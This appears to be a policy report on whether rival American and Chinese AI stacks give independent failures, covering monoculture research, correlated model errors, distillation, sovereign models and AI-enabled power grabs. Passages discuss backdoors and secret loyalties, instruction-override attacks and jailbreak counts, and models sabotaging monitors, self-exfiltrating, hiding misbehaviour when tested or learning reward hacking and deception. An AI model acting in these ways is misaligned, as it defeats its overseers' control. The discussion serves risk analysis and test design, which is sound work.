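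Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A private evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. (These figures assume that each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.) Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth 2.47 in total on average, compared with 2.48 if both use their own evaluators.

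Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two mild conditions on the rankings, an algorithm with this effect exists no matter how good the private evaluators are. It must be more accurate than the evaluators, but not by too much.

The loss in the example is under 1%, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in hiring markets of this kind. The paper's model does not cover blackouts or wars, but it explains why buyers may not create enough variety by themselves. Each government that picks the most accurate AI model for, say, analysing intelligence makes a sensible choice, but none of them counts the loss of an independent opinion.

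### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The best-known test of whether separately built systems have different flaws comes from software. Engineers had proposed making critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Voting works well only if the programs rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested 27 programs, each written by a different student at one of two American universities. The programs decided from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million test cases.

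Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, including programs written at different universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The student with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

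Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method criticised it, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccurate statements in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They also found overlapping failures, but voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, so imperfect diversity is still worth having.

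### Hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs fail together even when their programmers don't copy each other. Imagine everyone who might write a given program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would get input x wrong. θ(x) is near zero for an easy input and may be a half for a hard one.

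Now pick two of the programs at random. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the inputs differ in difficulty. Independent failures would give only (E[θ])². The two sides are equal only if every input is equally hard.

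Suppose every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and each of the remaining inputs makes half of all programs fail. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 25 inputs in a million. Instead they fail together on 2,500 in a million, because their failures all fall within the same 1% of inputs.

American and Chinese engineers could work completely separately and still build models that fail on the same hard cases. Attackers would make the overlap worse because they deliberately search for hard inputs. Controlling a very capable AI may be one of these hard cases, in which case both countries would struggle with it.

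Shared data adds to the overlap. If one example in a thousand is of some rare kind, a random data set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing that kind, and every model trained on a set that misses it has the same gap. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls below 1%. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that more data solves this kind of problem, but training again on the same data does not. American and Chinese developers train partly on the same public text, so they may share some of these gaps.

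The blocs also could not confirm by testing that their failures were independent of each other. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and catastrophes should be at least as rare as those failures.

### Which AI failures diversity could contain

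Separate models should help most against faults that begin in one model and have little to do with how hard a task is.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. Similarly, a bad update to one bloc's AI models would probably not affect the other's.

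A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. A spy who plants one in an American model doesn't also put it in a Chinese one. But different countries' models can be built from the same base model, as the maize varieties shared their cytoplasm. The Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects that build on models from the French company Mistral could all inherit a backdoor from those models.

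An attack may also exploit a weakness of one model, such as a phrase that makes it ignore its instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. If a bank used one model both to approve payments and to check them for fraud, the same trick might fool both agents. The bank could reduce this risk without a rival bloc by buying its two models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the split helps only through whatever extra variety Chinese models add.

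The hardest case to judge is a misaligned goal, one that a model's developers did not intend. If it arose by accident in a single training run, models from other runs would lack it, and engineers could use them to replace the faulty one. If it came from a training method that both blocs use, models in both blocs might have it. Diversity would also fail to protect against it if the faulty model copied itself onto servers abroad or attacked the other bloc's systems.

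Diversity doesn't protect against dangers that need only one unsafe model, such as a pathogen that someone designs with a model's help. Extra models only give the attacker more chances, unless they also speed up vaccines and other defences.

### Is monoculture as bad as critics say?

Raghavan, who helped develop the two-firm model, and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued that shared algorithms are less harmful than many scholars suppose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three complaints about such algorithms, mostly using the example of hiring.

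One complaint is that a shared algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out however firms choose, and one firm's runner-up may be the next firm's first choice. Another complaint is that a single test is easier to game or gives people less control over their prospects. They find that this can go either way, since using several tests favours people with the time and money to prepare for all of them.

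They give more weight to the complaint that a single algorithm wastes information. Separate algorithms together use more information, and in their simulations firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared an ordinary one. They also found that sharing a combined algorithm, which averaged all the separate scores, worked best, but they doubt that anyone would find it practical to build one.

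None of these complaints is about a sudden failure that hits every user at once, so the paper does not weaken the main case for diversity. The combined algorithm suggests that one AI stack could run several different models side by side and gain much of the benefit of diversity without rival blocs, although a single government could still switch off all the models.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture may be that it leads to too little exploration. In their simulation, people choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, everybody may abandon it. Groups that can't see one another's results are less likely to make the same mistake, so more of them learn how good the better option is. Similarly, one bloc might keep working on a promising method for controlling AI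 after the other had given up on it.

This is a good argument for separate research programmes, but not for secrecy. Hedden and Raghavan judged success by whether the combined results of all the groups pointed to the better option. Blocs that hid their findings from each other would lose much of the advantage.

Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether a monoculture exists. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right, the figure is 76%, even though neither model has influenced the other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that allowing for question difficulty reduced the apparent similarity of language models and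 sometimes reversed it.

They also point out that researchers usually infer that a question is hard because many models get it wrong. If all the models in a study are alike, their shared mistakes make the questions look hard, and the monoculture doesn't show up in the results.

Two models may fail together because they are alike or because the problem is hard. The harm is the same either way, but the cause affects how best to prepare. Adding a more unusual model helps when the models are too alike, but it may not help when the problem is hard. In that case, money would probably do more good spent on better testing or on a way to manage without AI.

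### Being able to switch

A second system protects people in a failing bloc only if they can use it. It has to run on their hardware, their government has to allow it, and their staff have to know how it works. Geer and colleagues saw the same problem with Windows. Microsoft had tied its programs so tightly to its operating system that customers could not easily leave, so their report demanded published interfaces that would let rival products work together.

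Separate national stacks make switching harder. An American power company whose software runs on Nvidia chips can't quickly move it to Huawei's. Washington limits government purchases of Chinese models, and China bars major firms from deploying Nvidia's advanced chips. A third country could keep both stacks ready, but pressure to take sides, such as the draft American letter telling partners to leave rival initiatives, could discourage that.

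Even if nobody can switch models, the split confines some failures to one bloc, and the other may be able to send help. But each bloc could end up with a monoculture. Suppose every American hospital relied on one American model and every Chinese hospital on one Chinese model. No hospital would have a spare, whereas in an open market with the same two models, a hospital could keep both.

Access to a second system also helps people notice failures. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, an example from Knight and Leveson. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways had a similar arrangement that turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. A company could likewise have a Chinese model check an American model's code, and stop work when the two disagreed, but only if it could legally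 use both and had a safe way to stop.

Open-weight models are the most practical backup at present. Any organisation with suitable chips can fall back on one, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July, provided it has downloaded and tested the model beforehand. Chinese users have less to fall back on, because the strongest American models are closed. China's proposed export controls could also take this backup away from users outside China, if the weights of its best new models are not released abroad.

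## Whether national models fail independently

A second national model protects people only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Nobody has yet measured how often American and Chinese models fail together in dangerous ways. But researchers have measured how often language models make the same ordinary mistakes, and the best models are more alike than one would expect from models with different makers.

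### When both models are wrong

Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so their overall agreement is weak evidence of shared flaws. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

Two public collections of exam results show that AI models often make the same mistakes. One has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed among the wrong options. The other has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. There, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

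Models from different companies matched only modestly less often than models from the same company. In the larger collection, two models with different makers and different architectures (the basic design of the network) matched about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8. In the smaller collection, accuracy mattered far more than the company. The researchers estimate that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 74% of the time even if rival companies made them.

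Kim and colleagues grouped the models by company and architecture rather than by country, so they did not measure how similar American and Chinese models are. If models from different companies differ so little, models from different countries may not differ much more, but this is a guess.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Those models came from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the simulation didn't test any Chinese models.

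Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a finer measure that accounts for each model's accuracy and the probability it gave to every option. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their tests included both countries' models. When Google's Gemma marked the answers of 38 models, for instance, 14 of them were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. But they did not report how alike the two countries' models were.

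AI models are increasingly used to check other models. A model judging others tends to favour those similar to itself, and it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given too. A company that used a Chinese model to check an American model's code would therefore miss the mistakes that both make.

Jo and colleagues found that this similarity shrinks, and sometimes reverses, when question difficulty is accounted for. This finding applies to both studies. The figures are best read as showing that strong models miss the same questions, without showing why.

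### Forecasts and simulated trades

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three American models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors, measured as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

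That comparison probably overstates how similar the models are. Each forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes every error the same way. Two forecasters who put every event near 50%, with small unrelated differences, would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The human figure comes from earlier research, so it may not be directly comparable with the models' figure. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

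Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the share price, its recent movement and analysts' opinions. They set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value, then compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs were more alike in this remaining behaviour, and whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. So two strong models from rival companies would tend to trade more alike than two weak models from one company.

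Averaging the decisions of many such models could remove only about half of the leftover variation, because the models shared the rest. The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. Ross and colleagues also compared companies rather than countries.

They then put AI traders, all Claude or Gemini models, into simulated markets. With accurate information, more AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. In another version, every trader read eight comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, less often than chance.

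Each market held copies of a single model, so this doesn't show that different models would be misled by the same false story. But a false story on the open web can reach both American and Chinese models, and it could then make them fail together even if they had nothing else in common.

### Weaknesses from a shared teacher

Of the five studies, the one on distillation comes closest to a danger that crosses between the blocs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. The fewer attacks it takes, the more the models' weaknesses overlap.

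The first group had eight open models from five developers, and breaking all eight took 5.4 attacks on average. The average fell to 4.1 after every model was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus, an American one. In a second group of five Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

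Testing one model at a time would have missed most of this. In a third group, of ten small models, shared robustness fell by 15% during training on DeepSeek's outputs, while average individual robustness fell by only 5%.

The groups included models and teachers from both China and the United States, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test whether a Chinese and an American model became more alike than two models from one country. Extra training can also weaken safeguards whatever the material, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, a government that kept an American and a Chinese model as backups for each other would want to know whether they had learned from the same teacher.

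### Data, design and training

Developers in both countries start from much the same public text, including Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Spiro found a hint that models may pick up human errors from this text. The topics on which the language models were too optimistic or too pessimistic closely matched those on which human forecasters had been before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the comparison covers only five topics.

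Nearly all leading models are also transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers on each side adopt the other's improvements. Most developers refine their models in similar ways, by rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that a computer can check. Ross and colleagues suggest that better models may pick out the same patterns in overlapping data, or that training to please human raters may push models towards one style, but nobody has separated these explanations.

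Whether a bloc can make its models more distinctive depends on why models make the same errors. Collecting different text could help if the main cause is shared training data, but not if it is a shared training method. Better models may also agree simply because their remaining errors are on the hardest questions, in which case even complete separation would not make them differ.

### Distillation across the divide

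In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to CyberScoop, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said on 8 September that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of those three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai.

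EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic later counted more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba from May to July 2026 and more than 23 million linked to Moonshot. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound."

The counts measure how much the companies allegedly collected, not how much it shaped their models. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But developers usually add such material late in training, when a model is learning how to reason and respond, so a small amount could greatly affect its behaviour.

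The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove that a particular model was distilled from another. In July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Other critics said that the accusation lacked evidence and that copyright does not protect a model's outputs (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

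Xian's timeline doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Customers also had access to Fable for a few days in June before the US government's directive, and Moonshot could have trained most of K3 earlier and used Fable's outputs only at the end. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the period up to August, mentions one illicit distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

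The Decoder offers indirect support for the accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. K3 did well on general tests but far worse than American models at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. But Moonshot might have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

There is less doubt that Chinese organisations in general train their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is also legal and common elsewhere.

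A distilled model may share its teacher's mistakes but lack its safeguards. In an April memo, Kratsios said that distillation could strip away the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Refusals to help criminals could disappear in the same way, because a developer chooses which answers to copy.

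American companies are now making their models harder to distill. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards leave distillers with 90–99% less data. Zhou explains that one safeguard stops users from altering a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. If the safeguards hold, Chinese models will probably become less similar to American ones. Under the earlier formulas, that lowers the chance that both blocs fail and raises the chance that at least one does.

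Chinese laboratories may also slow down instead of finding their own methods. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

### Sovereign models with foreign parents

Many national models are built on the same few base models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) tracks 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, covering data centres and data sets as well as models. Most of the model projects that disclose a base are adapted from foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those foreign bases are American. Llama is the most common, followed by France's Mistral and Google's Gemma. Projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the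 United Arab Emirates, use Chinese models.

Consensus Drift reports that when the index listed 139 projects, 40 model projects had disclosed how they were built. Of those, 23 (58%) used an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 bases those projects named.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most "sovereign" AI products from smaller companies also rest on foreign foundations. Independent developers have moved further towards Chinese models than governments have. In September 2025, 63% of newly adapted models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

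Models may share more hidden traits when they are built on the same base than when they learn from the same teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could acquire another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data the other had generated, such as lists of numbers. In their experiments, this happened only when the two models shared a base. If that holds generally, a hidden trait would spread more easily among adaptations of Llama than from Claude to Kimi.

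About 40% of the model projects in CNAS's index are now built from scratch, the highest share so far, because governments fear losing access to foreign models. These models should be the most independent, but all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. They suit narrow jobs, such as translating confidential documents for a Swiss canton, but few could replace a frontier model that failed.

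Nearly all of these projects also depend on one chip designer. *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026) reports that Nvidia has a 92% share in an index of sovereign models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips and most of those designed by its American rivals, so an earthquake in Taiwan could delay new supplies for most of the world at once. Huawei now relies mainly on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, which gives China some independence.

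The software is more widely shared. Developers in both countries build models with PyTorch, a free toolkit that began at Meta, and Huawei has adapted it to run on its own chips. Shared hardware and software can expose two models to the same security flaw, as the Log4j library did to the many programs that used it, but they don't make the models give the same wrong answer.

### Where American and Chinese models differ

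CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, tested American and Chinese models on the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | GPT-5 (US) | Claude Opus 4 (US) | Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | DeepSeek V3.1 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Advanced science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
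| Repairing software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The four models scored within about a point of one another on general knowledge. The widest gap was on hacking puzzles, where Claude Opus 4 scored much closer to both Chinese models than to GPT-5, the other American model. These results give little sign of two distinct national types, though similar scores don't prove that the models miss the same questions.

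The clearest national difference is censorship, which varies by language as well as by model. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. For example, censorship could contribute to a catastrophe if officials relied on a model that would not discuss a disease outbreak their government wanted to hide. A foreign model would then be a useful second opinion.

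In 2025, CAISI found that safeguards differed between DeepSeek's models and American ones. Such differences don't protect against misuse, because an attacker can choose the model that refuses least.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The code had serious flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained nothing political, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. If an American model doesn't have the same trigger, a power company that had both models write or review the code would have a good chance of noticing the flaws.

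### From wrong answers to dangerous behaviour

None of these measurements gives the common-cause share, b, which is the chance that whatever caused one bloc's failure has also struck the other. They mostly cover wrong answers that models give often, while a catastrophe would probably involve rare behavior, such as a model sabotaging its own monitoring or copying itself out of a test environment. Two models that choose the same wrong answer on a chemistry exam may still differ in whether they have reasons to deceive their operators and what those reasons are.

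A high correlation in everyday behaviour can weaken at the extremes. Suppose two models' tendencies to misbehave in different situations follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.77, Spiro's figure, and each model misbehaves only in the one situation in a thousand where its tendency is strongest. When one misbehaves, the other does so in the same situation about 23% of the time. That is far more than the 0.1% expected if the models were independent, but far less than 77%. If both models misbehaved because of the same flawed training method, the figure could be close to 100%.

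A direct test would give many American and Chinese models the same opportunities to misbehave dangerously, such as a way to switch off a monitor or to get a better score by hiding a failure. Testers would run each situation several times, in English and Chinese, and record which models misbehaved. They would compare pairs of models from the same country with pairs of one American and one Chinese model. The models in each pair should be about equally capable, because capability by itself makes models more alike. The set should also include models from other countries and models trained from scratch, because Jo and colleagues showed that when the models in a study are too similar, a flaw they share can look like a hard question.

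Testing whether two models fail in the same situations takes many trials when failures are rare. If one model misbehaves once in 10,000 situations, 100,000 situations would produce only about ten cases. If the other model behaved well in all ten, it could still share as many as a quarter of the first model's failures. With 100 cases and no overlap, testers could put the share below about 3%, but that would take a million situations. A more efficient method is to search for situations that make one model misbehave and then try those on all the others. Testers would have to search against each country's models in turn, or they would mostly find one side's weaknesses.

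Researchers would also have to check whether the models recognised the test. If American and Chinese models both behave well only when they detect signs of being monitored, both will pass, and the results will miss their shared flaw.

Britain's AISI and the US CAISI already have much of the access they would need to test whether national models fail independently, as their Kimi K3 assessment showed. However, the American models' trained refusals could still hide some behaviour.

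Another experiment is needed to test whether a training method creates the same dangerous goal in different models. Two teams could use different base models and different data but the same badly designed reward, such as one for passing a test rather than doing the work. If both models learned to cheat and then began deceiving their operators in similar ways, separate national data would offer little protection against that flaw. Using small open-weight models, university groups in Beijing and Boston could run this experiment and publish the results without access to either bloc's best systems.

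## Rival blocs as a check on concentrated power

Two national models may share many flaws, but different governments control them. This difference matters when the danger is a small group using AI to take and keep power, rather than an AI malfunctioning. If the whole world ran on one AI stack, whoever controlled it could spy on other countries, cut them off or dictate terms to them. A country with access to a rival stack could refuse those terms.

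In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI over five years. The experts rated centralisation of power among the five most severe, and gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if companies and governments take practical precautions. Competition between developers or states was also in the top five, but they put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 10% or less with those precautions. These figures are averages of opinion, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

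Concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from it has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Supporters of rival blocs believe that a rival can help correct it.

### A decisive advantage and a single world order

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a similar definition, under which the holder can get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state therefore doesn't qualify just by winning one war or leading in AI for a few years.

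Nobody knows whether AI could give one country a decisive military advantage over its rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions. The leader's military power would have to jump very quickly, because rivals could match or sabotage gradual progress. The leader would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and even disabling 95% of China's more than 600 warheads would leave about 30. Patell and Guest doubt that a leader could meet all the technical demands. But a smaller lead could still be enough to dominate weaker states or the leader's own citizens.

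A state that gained a decisive advantage could use it to stop every other AI programme by force, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes. The result would be a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that stays out of most people's lives.

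Bostrom thinks a good singleton could make the world safer by solving problems that independent states can't. With no rivals, it could avoid arms races and the wars they may cause. If people set it up before any state gained a decisive advantage, it could also prevent any state from gaining one and share the benefits of new technology more equally. It would not need to inspect a rival's data centres, and it could ban the release of a dangerous open-weight model worldwide.

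The drawback of a singleton is that if it goes bad, all of civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many becomes tyrannical or stagnant, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. In 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary to the West, which helped to bring down their government. If that government had ruled the whole world, they would have had nowhere to go. Better surveillance might also let a singleton detect and crush every challenge, and so last forever.

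### How AI concentrates power

Officials and workers who refuse to cooperate have stopped seizures of power. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and his government collapsed within days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person and never refuse, leak or go on strike. Even without a coup, a government that drew most of its income from automated industry would have less reason to care if workers stopped working. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI systems in these government and military roles would need to put constitutional principles above their operators' instructions, as soldiers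 should when given an illegal order.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions or tendencies to serve a particular person or group. An executive or a few engineers could build one into a model during training. The government might then install the model in its army and ministries without knowing about the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues warn that a model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

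A third danger is that the leaders of an AI project could keep a much stronger model for themselves and run many copies of it to plan a takeover, hack opponents or look for gaps in constitutional safeguards. Everyone else would have to defend themselves with weaker models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes slower ways a leading company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent, such as filing patents on an enormous scale or shaping regulation.

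Whoever controls a stack also has power over its foreign users, as the US government showed when it cut them off from Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. A rival stack is most useful against this kind of power, because foreigners can switch to it.

A rival bloc does much less to prevent a seizure of power within a country. A Chinese model can't stop an American president from replacing soldiers with machines. A Chinese intelligence agency that discovered a secret loyalty in an American model might publicise it, but might prefer to exploit it. Chinese testers also have little chance of finding one, since they don't have the weights of the strongest American models. The rival could even be behind the seizure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which someone takes over a powerful system through a backdoor planted through a cyberattack or by an engineer.

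### If one bloc falls

Suppose one worldwide stack has a 5% chance of falling to a small group that then rules everyone. For two independent blocs of equal size with the same risk, the earlier figures apply: a 0.25% chance that both fall and a 9.5% chance that exactly one does. Let c be the chance that a group that has seized one bloc goes on to conquer the other. Then

Chance of worldwide rule = 0.25% + 9.5% × c

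This is below 5% as long as c is below 50%. But rivalry may make each bloc easier to seize. If it doubled each bloc's chance of being seized, from 5% to 10%, there would be an 18% chance that exactly one was seized and a 1% chance that both were. The split would then lower the chance of worldwide rule only if c were below about 22%. Even if neither bloc could conquer the other, the expected share of humanity living under such a group would double, from 5% to 10%.

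A bloc with a decisive strategic advantage could almost certainly conquer the other, so c would be close to 100%. A rival bloc therefore offers the least protection in the situation that people who favor rival blocs fear most. Keeping c low requires the rival to stay close behind the leader, but a close race gives both sides more reason to neglect safety.

A leading state could instead try to convince others that it would never threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and see two difficulties with it. A consequence that would deter the United States from breaking its word today, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial once it had overwhelming power. Its leaders could also change, or their aims could change as domination came within reach. They therefore consider steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the leading state to break its promise,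 though some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They think reassurance is more feasible if other states doubt that domination is possible or that the United States wants it.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a similar choice within one bloc, comparing several competing AGI projects with a single project that works closely with the US government.

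A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government, since several projects would have to share the president's attention. All of this would make it easier for insiders to keep the strongest models for themselves or to hide a secret loyalty.

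On the other hand, a single project would end the race between Western companies and might protect its models better from theft. Forethought doubts these benefits would be large. Regulation could slow several companies down, and competitors have some reason to publish safety research and examine each other's systems. Merging the Western projects might also lead China to merge its own and try harder to steal American models.

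The essay tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but warns against being sure either way. Its judgement depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 40% might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

They also suggest that a government could limit a leading project's advantage by requiring it to submit to outside oversight, offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. These measures might prevent a decisive advantage without a rival bloc, but the government would have to be willing to enforce them on a project that might be its own.

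The case for several Western projects doesn't support having two rival blocs. Forethought assumes that China competes whether the West has one project or several, and it treats that rivalry mainly as a source of racing and theft. American companies can check each other partly because the same courts can hold them all to the law.

### When rivalry concentrates power at home

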